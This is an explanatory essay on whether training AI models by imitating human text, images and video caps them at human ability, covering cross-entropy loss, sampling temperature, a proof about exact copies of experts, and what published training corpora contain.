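# Why imitating human text, images and video does not limit an AI to human level

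## Imitation training and four meanings of "human level"

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to what comes next in a text. Developers make one by running a neural network over an enormous body of writing, the corpus, and adjusting the network's numbers (its parameters) so that the words people wrote get higher probabilities. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude start out this way. Developers usually call this process pretraining, but "imitation training" is more descriptive because the process measures only how well the model's predictions match what people wrote.

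The human-level cap is the claim that a model trained only by imitation cannot become more capable than the people it imitates. Cleo Nardo (2022), in *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?*, thinks the claim is false but reconstructs the reasoning behind it sympathetically. Someone at a party had suggested to Nardo that language models could not get past human intelligence and knowledge because they learn from internet text, which humans wrote. On this view, a future model, "GPT-N", could predict the text just by modelling the people who wrote it. It would not need to know the genome of the next pandemic virus, because nobody knows that genome and so it is not in the text. The same goes for proofs of theorems that are too hard for any human.

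The theorem example is now out of date. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, mentions an AI-built proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and a single batch of hundreds of AI-written mathematical manuscripts. But the models that now do mathematics at this level have had extensive training beyond imitation, so their results do not show whether imitation alone has a ceiling.

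### Predicting the next token

A model handles text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or a piece of a word (about three quarters of an English word on average). At every position it takes in the text so far and gives a probability to each token in its vocabulary. Take the sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra", pretend that each word is one token, and suppose a half-trained model gives these made-up probabilities to the words that actually follow:

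| Text so far | Next token | Probability | Minus log |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | capital | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| The capital | of | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| The capital of | Australia | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| The capital of Australia | is | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| The capital of Australia is | Canberra | 0.60 | 0.51 |

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines the cross-entropy loss as the average of minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. The last column lists these values. They add up to 10.64, and dividing by five gives 2.13. A model choosing blindly among about 8.4 equally likely tokens at each step would get the same score. A token adds nothing to the loss if the model gave it a probability of one, and adds more the lower its probability was. Training computes the loss for a batch of text, adjusts every parameter slightly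 in the direction that lowers it, and repeats with the next batch.

Most of the loss in this sentence comes from "capital" and "Australia", because the model failed to guess what the writer would choose to talk about. The one word that carries the fact adds only 0.51. The loss is calculated the same way for a fact about the world as for a writer's whim, since both are just next tokens to predict.

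### Where the loss is lowest

Suppose the words "The capital of Australia is" occur a thousand times in the corpus, and that people being what they are, 600 of the writers continue with "Canberra", 300 with "Sydney" and 100 with "Melbourne". Consider three models:

- One gives exactly these frequencies, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Its average loss on the next word is 0.90.
- One gives a third to each city. Its loss is 1.10.
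- One gives 0.9 to Canberra and 0.05 to each of the others. Its loss is 1.26.

The third model is the most accurate about Australian geography but gets the worst score, because the scoring penalizes it heavily on the 400 occasions when the writer was wrong.

This holds in general. Write $p_i$ for the frequency of token $i$ in the data after some given text, and $q_i$ for the model's probability. The average loss splits in two:

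$$-\sum_i p_i \ln q_i \;=\; -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i \;+\; \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The first term on the right is the entropy of the data, which does not depend on the model. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model is from the data. It is never negative, because $\ln x \le x-1$ implies that its negative, $\sum_i p_i \ln(q_i/p_i)$, is at most $\sum_i q_i - \sum_i p_i$, which is at most zero. It equals zero only when $q_i = p_i$ for every token. In the example, the entropy is 0.90, and the overconfident model's divergence adds another 0.36. *Foundation-Preserving Optimization in Generalized Eigenspace* (2026) proves the same identity for whole sequences of tokens.

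So with unlimited data, and a network flexible enough to represent any function, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match those of the data. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) adds that the objective therefore favours calibrated probabilities, which match observed frequencies. These are frequencies in the text, though. A 60% probability on "Canberra" means that 60% of writers put that word there, even though Canberra is certainly Australia's capital.

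Real models have limited data and capacity. In *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, Izzo (2026) measured how closely the predictions of real models match their training text, using Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. He sampled strings of various lengths and frequencies from the training corpus, counted what followed each string, and compared the counts with the models' probabilities. The two matched almost perfectly for 20% of the sample but were far apart for many other strings. The match generally improved with larger models and more training.

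Some of that gap is due to sparse counts. A string of twenty or more tokens seldom occurs twice in a corpus unless somebody copied the whole passage, so counting gives probability 1 to the only continuation on record. Most of what people type into a chatbot has never been written before, so there is nothing to count, and the model's output depends on how it generalises from other texts.

The minimum also doesn't determine what goes on inside the network. In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Scott Alexander compares next-token prediction to reproduction in human evolution, which shaped the brain even though a person doing arithmetic is not thinking about having children. One of his examples is Anthropic's research on how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The researchers found that the network represents quantities such as the position in the line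 as points on helices in a six-dimensional space and compares them by rotating the helices, which is very different from storing a list of tokens that tend to come before a line break.

### Base models, later training and temperature

The human-level cap is primarily a claim about base models, which have had only imitation training. Jurafsky and Martin describe two stages that usually follow. In instruction tuning, developers continue training with the same cross-entropy loss on a smaller collection of instructions paired with good responses. This is still imitation, but of chosen examples. In preference alignment, a judge, usually a person, marks which of two responses is better, and developers train the model towards the preferred kind. They often do this by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own outputs for succeeding instead of for matching a human example.

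To get text out of a base model, a program draws one token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. The temperature $T$ is a setting that changes the draw. It raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they sum to 1:

$$p_i^{(T)} = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At $T=1$ the probabilities don't change, and the model that copied the thousand writers answers "Canberra" 60% of the time. At $T=0.5$ the formula squares each probability, giving 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, which rescale to 78%, 20% and 2%. At $T=0.1$ the model answers "Canberra" 99.9% of the time. High temperatures bring the probabilities closer together, so at $T=10$ the three cities get 36%, 34% and 30%.

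Lowering the temperature makes the most probable continuation even more probable, without adding any information to the model. If most of the writers had said Sydney, the model would now almost always be wrong. Still, a perfect copy of a population in which 40% get the answer wrong can be right 999 times in 1,000 with no further training. The claimed cap depends on how a model was trained, so it applies to a base model run at low temperature.

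### Images, audio and video

The tokens in this procedure don't have to be words. *Emu3.5* (2025) describes a model from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence with a single vocabulary of 151,854 text tokens and 131,072 vision tokens. A separate network, the tokenizer, compresses each picture into a grid of vision tokens, roughly one for every square of 16 by 16 pixels, which go in the same sequence as the text tokens. The developers trained the model by next-token prediction on about 13 trillion tokens, mostly from 63 million internet videos. The videos total around 790 years of footage, from which the developers kept about one frame every four seconds and interleaved the frames with transcripts of the speech.

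Sound works in much the same way. The survey *Towards General Auditory Intelligence* (2025) explains how a program called a neural codec turns a sound wave into a sequence of codes from a fixed list. A model can then learn to predict the next code. *MiMo-Audio* (2025) describes a model trained this way on more than 100 million hours of speech, which would take one person over 11,000 years to hear.

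Rounding a patch of an image to the nearest code discards detail before the main network receives it, a bottleneck that *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) points out. Some developers therefore avoid this rounding. Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Modeling*, trained one model on text by next-token prediction and on images and video frames by flow matching, a form of the diffusion technique behind many image generators. They mixed the numerical representation of each picture with random noise, in random proportions, and trained the network to predict the direction that leads from the noise to the picture. To generate an image, the network starts from pure noise and follows its own predictions for 25 steps. The loss is a squared error, and the network doesn't choose from a list of tokens, but the ideal is the same as for text.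 With unlimited data and capacity, the generated pictures would have the same distribution as the pictures in the corpus.

### Four levels

That leaves the other half of the cap, the words "human level". As Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* complains, people differ enormously in how well they do any given mental task. A beginner at chess and the world champion both play at a human level. At least four different things can go by the name:

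| Level | A model passes it if |
|---|---|
| Typical person | it does better than the median adult at most mental tasks |
| Best at one task | it beats every human at some task, however poor it is at others |
| Best at every task | it equals or beats the top human at each task, all in one system |
| Humanity together | it outdoes a very large, well-organised group of experts working for years |

Genewein and colleagues set the bar for artificial general intelligence (AGI) at roughly the typical person: the median human on most cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets it a little higher, at a well-educated adult. The standard examples of the second level are AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Genewein and colleagues count each as superhuman in only one domain, so they don't call either a superintelligence.

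No one has ever reached the third level, since even the best surgeon is not also the best number theorist. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) observes that people cannot simply copy skills from one another, while software could in theory have them all. It adds that a single system combining every ability machines already had would on average outperform any person, "but perhaps not humanity as a whole". Definitions that rank intelligence on a single scale tend to leave out this level. One definition collected in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) goes from the average human to the most intelligent human and then to something vastly beyond both, as if the most intelligent human were the best at everything.

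Genewein and colleagues define the level of humanity as a whole unusually concretely, as what tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts could achieve by working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. They limit the technology because the experts could otherwise build a superintelligence first and use it to solve the problem.

A cap at one of these levels is the claim that imitation alone cannot take a model past it. That claim can be false for one level and true for the next. A model might know more than the typical person about nearly everything and still perform worse than the specialist in every field. It might beat all humans at one game and be mediocre elsewhere, or match the top specialist in each field and still produce less than a whole research field does in a decade. The levels are not strictly ordered, since AlphaGo passed the second without coming near the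 first.

The people a model imitates need not be at any of these levels. If a model trained on chess games between club players beats all of those players, it has exceeded the cap as stated, but a grandmaster may still beat it easily. Such results refute the general principle that a copy cannot surpass its originals, but they do not show that a model trained on the best human work would surpass the best humans.

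The top two levels are also closer together for software than for people. Genewein and colleagues point out that developers can copy an AI system exactly, including its memories, run the copies in parallel and speed them up with more computing power. In their account, a single superintelligence can consist of millions of these instances. So even if each instance were limited to the level of the best human at every task, that limit alone would not keep a million of them below the level of humanity as a whole.

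## The argument that an imitator cannot beat the people it copies

The best argument for the human-level cap comes from the loss. In the Canberra example, the model that was most accurate about geography got the worst score because it made fewer mistakes than the writers. Training pushes a model to become as accurate as the writers, then penalises any further gain in accuracy.

If so, modeling the people who wrote a text is enough to predict it, and training does not reward going further. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research plan for getting AI systems to do what their users want, assumed that an imitator, however faithful, does no better than whoever it copies. It allowed that a machine might carry out the same steps faster and more consistently than a person. Some researchers also see safety in imitation. Cohen and Hutter (2025), for example, point out in *Imitation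 Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that no human has ever taken over the world.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, describe a more general form of this argument. The process that generated the data is a perfect model of itself, so no other model can predict the data better on average. People often conclude that a model cannot extract more structure from the data than went into making it. Finzi and colleagues accept the premise but reject the conclusion, because it doesn't account for a real model's limited computing power. A model with too little computing power to re-run the original process has to find regularities that the process never used.

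### Less pressure to exceed people

Nadav Brandes (2023), in *Language Models are a Potentially Safe Path to Human-Level AGI*, accepts that a language model could in theory exceed human level, but expects imitation training to push it that way much less than reinforcement learning would. He points out that a model that learns chess or Go by predicting human moves ends up weaker than AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned by playing against itself, without any human games. He argues that a language model's abilities, unlike AlphaZero's, stay tied to human ones. He sees "no reason whatsoever" for a language model to learn a fact that no human has ever known and that has no bearing on how people think.

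The chess comparison supports the claim about relative pressure, but it only shows that the imitator ends up weaker than AlphaZero. The imitator could still be much stronger than the players it copied. Brandes's condition about unknown facts is also harder to meet than it looks. Nobody in the seventeenth century knew about vitamin C, but vitamin C deficiency affected what ships' surgeons wrote about their crews on long voyages. A model that worked out the pattern would have predicted their journals better.

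### Extrapolating from the smartest authors

Roger Dearnaley (2023) argues in *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM* that a model could not get very far past the people who wrote its corpus by extrapolating from them. ("FOOM" is slang for an AI rapidly improving itself to far beyond human intelligence.) He treats a language model as a simulator of those people. A very large model might be superhuman at simulating, and portray an average person more convincingly than any novelist or actor could, but the person it portrayed would still be average. Dearnaley imagines a network big enough to simulate someone with an IQ of 1,000, by which he means roughly ten times the computation needed to simulate an ordinary person. As a base model, it would never simulate such a person, because nobody like that wrote any of the corpus.

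The corpus contains a little text by people with IQs up to about 160, a level that roughly one person in 30,000 reaches. Dearnaley guesses that developers could get a model to extrapolate from there to 180 ("probably"), 200 ("maybe") or 220 ("perhaps"), and he allows 240 to be generous. He thinks extrapolation gets harder because the differences that higher intelligence makes build on one another. It is easy to predict that a smarter person would solve the same problems faster and with fewer mistakes, but much harder to predict which problems only they could solve, or what they would know if they had grown up in a whole society of people like themselves. His evidence is that genius characters in films tend to make the same predictable mistakes.

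Dearnaley argues that to go further, developers would need these simulated people to write a new internet, and then train a new model on it. He assumes that a model of someone with an IQ of 240 needs at least 2.4 times as many parameters as a model of someone with an IQ of 100. By the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which relate a model's best size to the amount of training data, it also needs 2.4 times as much text. Each word of that text takes 2.4 times as much computation to write. The total is $2.4^2$, or nearly six, times the computation needed to simulate the writing of the first internet, which developers got almost for free. Every further $k$-fold increase in intelligence multiplies the computation by $k^2$.

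These figures are guesses, and IQ is a poor scale for them because a score only ranks people against each other. On the usual bell curve, fewer than one person in $10^{20}$ would score 240, and only about a hundred billion people have ever lived. So even if Dearnaley is right, his limit is above every human in history. He agrees in the comments that cheap, fast AI at that level would be "very transformative", but doubts whether progress would keep accelerating from there.

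Dearnaley also makes two exceptions. Groups of people write Wikipedia articles and scientific papers slowly, with many rounds of editing, so a model that produces text of that quality in a single pass already does something the human authors can't. And in fields where a computer can easily check answers, such as mathematics and perhaps coding, models might generate their own training data and far surpass people. Mathematics has since moved largely in that direction, though with models whose training went well beyond imitation.

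*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) finds no reason to believe that pure imitation would generalise beyond the ability of the people imitated. A model that predicts people could do better, because a user could ask it what someone more capable than anyone in the corpus would write, if such a person came to exist. But even this method could produce only what some conceivable human could.

### The soft cap

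Silver and Sutton, two leading figures in reinforcement learning, write in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that imitation on its own "likely cannot" achieve superhuman intelligence across many important topics, because new theorems and technologies lie beyond what people currently understand and so can't be in human data. They add that a system trained on the thoughts and expert answers of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, one from 1,000 years ago in terms of God, and one from 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. People got from each way of thinking to the next by making hypotheses and running experiments. Silver and Sutton expect that an AI without similar contact with the world will go on repeating what people already believe, however sophisticated it is.

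A commenter on the blog post *On Dwarkesh's 3rd Podcast With Tyler Cowen* calls the resulting limit a "soft cap". Humanity has already sampled reality in many ways and compressed the results into language, so a model trained on language gets much of its picture of the world without making those observations itself. To learn what people have not found out, it would have to sample reality directly, which takes far more data for each thing learned. The commenter suggests that developers would not go to such lengths to collect human text if raw recordings were just as useful. On this view, AI will probably overtake people at some point, but the need for new observations will slow it down a lot.

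Both arguments are weaker because human writing contains more than what people have understood, including observations that nobody has made full sense of. Kepler worked out his laws of planetary motion largely from measurements that Tycho Brahe had already written down. Silver and Sutton are right that somebody had to look at the sky, but Kepler could rely on someone else's observations. How much a model could still find in existing records is an open question, and the strength of the soft cap depends on the answer.

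### A proof for exact copies

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, turn the cap into a theorem about a model that copies its sources exactly. They call each source an expert, however skilled or unskilled it is. Expert $i$ gives answer $y$ to question $x$ with probability $f_i(y|x)$, and there are $k$ experts. To make the training data, draw questions at random and give each one to an expert picked at random, with all experts equally likely. The answers then follow the mixture

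$$\bar f(y|x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y|x).$$

A reward $r(x,y)$ measures how good an answer is. In an exam it could be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The score of any answerer $f$, whether person or model, is its average reward over the test questions:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\sum_y f(y|x)\, r(x,y)\Big].$$

The trained model, $\hat f$, is the function with the lowest cross-entropy loss on this data, given unlimited data and no restriction on what the network can represent. Zhang and colleagues define transcendence as

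$$R(\hat f) > \max_i R(f_i),$$

which means that the model scores higher than the best single expert. Their Proposition 1 is that this never happens if the model answers with its learned probabilities unchanged.

The proof is short. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal those in the data, so $\hat f = \bar f$. The score is also linear in the probabilities: the formula multiplies each one by a fixed reward and adds up the results. The score of the mixture is therefore the average of the experts' scores:

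$$R(\hat f) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\sum_y \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y|x)\, r(x,y)\Big] = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i).$$

The last step holds because an average can't be larger than the largest number in it.

If three people score 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 on an exam, a model that copies their mixture behaves as if it picked one of them at random for each question and gave that person's answer. Its score is $(0.6+0.7+0.8)/3 = 0.7$, so it beats the weakest of the three, ties with the middle one and loses to the best. Adding a fourth person who scores 0.9 raises the model's score to 0.75, but it also raises the best human score to 0.9. An exact copy equals its best source only when all the sources are equally good and otherwise does worse, so the proposition is stricter than the cap it supports.

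A common reply to the argument for a cap is that a language model imitates nearly everyone instead of a single person. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives this reply to the hope that imitation would keep AI at a human level. Proposition 1 shows that this reply isn't enough on its own. A model that imitates a million experts still gets their average score, just as one that imitates three does, so having many authors helps only if something else in the set-up also changes.

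Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, ran an experiment that fits the proposition. They took a large network of facts, replaced the names with fictional ones, and created simulated experts who each knew a set share of the facts and had the rest wrong. They then trained GPT-2, a small language model from OpenAI, on ten million paragraphs written by these experts. At temperature 1, the model got about as many facts right as each expert did. All the experts in a given run knew the same share of the facts, so the model roughly matched both the average expert and the best one.

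### What the proof assumes

To get from Proposition 1 to a cap on real AI systems, five premises have to hold:

1. Every expert answers every kind of question equally often.
2. The program that produces the model's outputs draws them at temperature 1.
3. The test questions resemble the training data.
4. People alone determined what the data contains.
5. No other training follows.

Each of these fails for real systems, and the following sections take them one at a time.

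Equal shares matter less than they seem to. If the best of the three exam-takers had written 80% of the data and the others 10% each, the copy would score 0.77, which is still below 0.8. The trouble starts when the shares depend on the question, as they do if lawyers write most of the text about law. Write $w_i(x)$ for the share of answers to question $x$ that come from expert $i$, and $r_x(f_i)$ for that expert's average reward on the question. The copy's score becomes

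$$R(\hat f) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i(x)\, r_x(f_i)\Big].$$

The shares now vary along with the rewards, so the sum no longer reduces to an average of the experts' overall scores, and the proof fails. On each question, though, the copy's expected reward is still a weighted average of the experts' rewards, so it can't beat the best expert on that question. If this were the only premise that failed, a model could at most match the best of its sources at every task, which no person has ever done.

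Temperature matters because the proof applies only when the model's output probabilities are an average of the experts' probabilities. At low temperature they are not, which is how the copy in the Canberra example could be right far more often than the writers. In the setting that Zhang and colleagues analyse, transcendence requires some change of this kind to the output probabilities.

The loss determines the model's answers only for questions that occur in the data, so Zhang and colleagues assume that every possible question has some chance of appearing there. They acknowledge that chess, their main test case, doesn't meet this assumption, because there are so many possible games that the training data can't cover the positions after about move 15. In a position absent from training, the model's move depends on how the network generalises, and the proposition doesn't rule out a move better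 or worse than every expert's.

The theorem does not require the experts to be human, so nature can count as one of them. When a physicist reports a surprising measurement, the number came from nature, and the physicist could not have predicted it. Since nature always produces the actual result of an experiment, a limit at the level of the best expert would no longer be a human limit. A commenter on *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM* similarly suggested that predicting an experimental biology paper very accurately might require a superhuman model of biology.

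Finally, the proposition applies only to the function that minimises cross-entropy on the experts' answers. The reinforcement learning that usually follows this imitation training adjusts the model to raise the reward directly, so the model no longer copies the mixture and its score need not equal the experts' average.

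## What the training data contains, and how far it exceeds one person's experience

The proof for exact copies assumes that a corpus is a collection of answers from $k$ experts. Most of what outsiders know about real corpora comes from a few groups that publish their data, or at least its proportions, along with their models.

One of these groups is the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle. Its report *Olmo 3* (2025) lists the sources for the main stage of imitation training of an English-language model, 5.93 trillion tokens in all:

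| Source | Tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4.51 trillion | 76.1% |
| Academic PDFs | 805 billion | 13.6% |
| Program code from GitHub | 409 billion | 6.9% |
| Web pages about mathematics | 152 billion | 2.6% |
| Preprints in their original typesetting code | 51 billion | 0.9% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 2.5 billion | 0.04% |

The web pages come from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The developers began with 104 of its crawls, which held 252.6 billion documents from before 2025. Filters for spam, length and language removed 85% of these. Three quarters of the remainder were copies or near-copies of other documents, and removing them left 9.7 billion.

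The developers then decided how much of each source to use. They trained many small models on different mixtures, tested them on mathematics, code and general questions, and calculated which mixture should score best. The final mixture contains about three copies of the code, more than four copies of the mathematics pages, and little more than half of the web text, so it is not a fair sample of what people write. The share $w_i(x)$ that each source contributes, which the proof took as given, is partly the developers' choice, and they choose it to make the model better at tests.

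Larger corpora have much the same ingredients. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes training on 20 trillion tokens of text. Web pages, including machine-written versions of them, make up about 49% of the first 15 trillion and 38% of the last 5 trillion. In *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a Korean model, academic papers (with a few patents and legal documents) make up 16.7% of the first and longest stage of training. Code makes up 8.6% of that stage and 18.8% of the second. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest corpus among these open accounts, about 27 trillion tokens, and lists every source.

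Books are harder to find in these accounts. Olmo 3's list has no row for them, but *ModernELECTRA* (2026), which describes a small model for classifying and searching text, counts them separately. Out-of-copyright books from Project Gutenberg make up 0.2% of the data in the model's first training stage and 6.7% in its last, which is much shorter.

The mix of languages also depends on what the developers want. Olmo 3's developers removed everything that wasn't English. Droste and colleagues raised German to 15.3% of the data for their second phase, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* lists eleven languages besides English.

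### What the leading developers disclose

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish no such breakdown for their leading models. Even developers who let anyone download their models seldom do. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward*, checked the documentation of 41 releases from 17 families of models. Of these, 37 gave the size of the corpus, but only three met the standard for describing its subject areas and only two for its languages. Meta's report on the first Llama model named the data sources and gave their proportions, while its later Llama reports give only broader categories.

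The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content on an official template (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*). The duty has applied since August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were already on the market when the duty began.

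The template asks for sizes in broad bands. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports the top band for every kind of data: more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, reports the same bands for text and images and lists no audio or video. It also mentions "acquired physical texts", presumably printed books. The top bands have no upper limit, so a developer with 11 trillion tokens and one with 200 trillion would report the same band.

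The summaries don't give the share of each source, and they describe the sources vaguely. The template asks for the most relevant domain names, but Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) mentions public websites in the "educational, government, legal, and research sectors". OpenAI and Anthropic also describe kinds of site instead of naming any. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, found that no developer named the specific sites it had crawled, and that most of those using Common Crawl didn't say which of its crawls they had used. The lab's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since grown to 80 summaries. It grades GPT-6 Astra's summary C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness.

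Open corpora are the best available guide to what the leading models are trained on, but they may miss material that only a rich company can buy. OpenAI reports obtaining private archives through partnerships and working with experienced professionals to create examples of real office work. If the cap on a model's ability depends on the best expert in its data, a modest amount of commissioned work by very good people could matter more than another trillion tokens of web pages.

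### Lifetimes of reading

Oh and Linzen (2026), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, estimate that a typical English-speaking child has met at most 100 million words by the age of 12. They contrast this with "15 trillion words" in Llama 3's training data, but that figure counts tokens. At three quarters of a word per token, it is about 11 trillion words, more than 110,000 times the child's total.

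Adults read more. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for two hours every day gets through 30,000 words a day, 11 million a year and about 660 million in 60 years. Using that as one lifetime of reading:

| Text | Tokens | Words, roughly | Lifetimes of reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks in Olmo 3's corpus | 2.5 billion | 1.9 billion | 3 |
| Academic PDFs in Olmo 3's corpus | 805 billion | 600 billion | 900 |
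| Olmo 3's whole main corpus | 5.93 trillion | 4.4 trillion | 6,700 |
| Llama 3's corpus | 15 trillion | 11 trillion | 17,000 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra's corpus | 20 trillion | 15 trillion | 23,000 |

The conversion is rough, especially for code and formulas, but no reasonable correction would close the gap. Counting speech narrows it a little. In *The Unexpected Power of Large Language Models*, Andrew Ng estimates that a child hears around 10 million words a year, and 70 years at that rate would about double the lifetime total. Ng also calculates that a person reading day and night would read about 130 million words a year. At that rate, reading the text used to train Nemotron 3 Ultra would take about 115,000 years.

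Much of the text is repetitive or not worth reading, so the number of lifetimes overstates how much there is to learn. But even the encyclopedia articles, which are 0.04% of Olmo 3's corpus, would take an ordinary reader three lifetimes, and the academic papers would take hundreds. Each author in the corpus has therefore read only a tiny part of it. Having many authors isn't enough to refute the cap, as the proof showed, but a model that can combine their knowledge has access to far more than any one of them does.

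The network also can't store all of its training text. Nemotron 3 Ultra has 550 billion parameters, which take up about 1.1 terabytes at two bytes each. Its training text, at about four characters per token, would fill around 80 terabytes. Even compressed, most of that text wouldn't fit word for word, so the network can only keep the passages that recur often and the patterns that help with many predictions.

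### What a child takes in through the eyes

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a comparison in 2024 that favours the child. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. Around two million nerve fibres lead from the eyes to the brain, and LeCun assumed that each carries ten bytes a second:

$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2{,}000{,}000 \times 10 \approx 1.2 \times 10^{15} \text{ bytes}$$

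He estimated a large language model's training text at $10^{13}$ tokens of two bytes each, or $2 \times 10^{13}$ bytes, so the child had taken in roughly 50 times as much data. In later talks he lowered the child's rate to one byte a second per fibre and raised the model's training text to $3 \times 10^{13}$ tokens of three bytes each, which makes both totals about $10^{14}$ bytes.

The ratio depends a lot on the assumptions, but even the lower estimate implies that a four-year-old has received about as much raw data through the eyes as a large model gets from text. Very little of that visual experience was ever written down. Language models have had little direct contact with the data children use to learn how objects fall, bend and spill, and this may well hold them back at physical tasks.

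But bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. A bedroom wall looks almost the same from one second to the next, so most of the signal from the eyes repeats what came just before. Children who are blind from birth miss nearly all of LeCun's $10^{14}$ bytes and still learn to speak and reason. The child has also seen only a few homes and streets, while the corpus covers medicine, law, chemistry and the history of most countries. LeCun's estimate is a reason to expect gaps in what a model learns from text, but it doesn't imply a limit on what the model can do in subjects that text covers well.

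Developers can also add video. The videos used to train Emu3.5 last over 400 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake, although the developers used only a small fraction of the frames. The million hours or more in OpenAI's summary equal at least two human lifetimes of waking hours. But OpenAI says it used audio and video partly through transcripts and captions, so GPT-6 Astra may have processed far fewer hours as video. A person looking at one still image per second for 16 hours a day would need almost 48 years to see a billion.

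Video does leave out what a child learns by acting. A toddler who pushes a cup off the table learns what pushing does and can try it again with a different cup, while a model trained on recordings is limited to what other people happened to try.

### Where the content came from

Developers sort their data by where they found it. To judge the cap, it is more useful to sort it by what determined the content:

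| Origin | Examples | Where it turns up |
|---|---|---|
| People made it up | novels, opinions, small talk | Project Gutenberg; Reddit posts in the corpus of *Nemotron 3 Ultra* |
| People worked it out over days or longer | proofs, tested programs, heavily edited articles | academic papers and code, about a fifth of the corpus in *Olmo 3* |
| People copied it down from the world | election results, laboratory measurements, ships' logs | scattered through papers, news and reference works |
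| Instruments recorded it | photographs, sound, video | most of the images, audio and video |
| Machines wrote it | translations, generated quiz questions | synthetic data in nearly all recent corpora |

A single document can contain all five. In a paper on a new drug, the authors came up with the wording of the introduction, spent weeks on the statistics, and copied the patients' outcomes from hospital records. A scanner produced an image, and a chatbot may have polished the English. So we can't use the published tables to work out what share of the data comes from each origin. Academic papers make up 14% of Olmo 3's corpus, but nobody has counted how many of those tokens are measurements and how many are the authors' opinions about them.

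The argument that imitation limits an AI to human level is strongest for invented text. When a novelist decides that the heroine's coat is green, the only facts that could help a better predictor guess the color are the novelist's habits and the rest of the story. The argument is weaker for worked-out text such as proofs, because a proof that takes a minute to read may have taken a month to find. It is weakest for measurements and recordings, because the writer or photographer did not decide their content.

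Filtering also changes these proportions. Olmo 3's developers discarded academic PDFs that were more than 30% tables or more than 20% numbers. This presumably removed a lot of badly extracted text, but it also removed the documents with the most measurements.

### Machine-written text

Machine-written text gets into a corpus in two ways: developers generate it on purpose, and crawlers pick it up from the web.

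According to OpenAI's summary, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 were among the models that generated training data for GPT-6 Astra, partly to fill in subjects, languages and formats where other data is scarce. NVIDIA used Alibaba's open Qwen models to write 5.4 million summaries of court cases, and quiz questions about facts in Wikipedia articles. When NVIDIA added the quiz questions to the last 100 billion tokens of a smaller model's training, that model's score on a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, rose from 40% to 50%. The facts were already in Wikipedia, so the gain probably came from presenting them in a form closer to the test.

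Translation can produce even larger amounts of text. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) describes a corpus made by machine-translating a sample of 155 million English documents into 36 languages. The corpus contains 4.8 trillion tokens, four fifths the size of Olmo 3's main corpus. For many of the smaller European languages, it is the largest open training corpus, so a model trained on it would learn those languages mostly from machine-translated text.

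*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) examined 5.1 million web pages from Common Crawl, dating from January 2019 to August 2026. The researchers ran AI-writing detectors on the pages and corrected for the detectors' errors, using pages from before 2022 to estimate how often the detectors flag human writing by mistake. By August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that AI had written or edited, up from almost none before 2022. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

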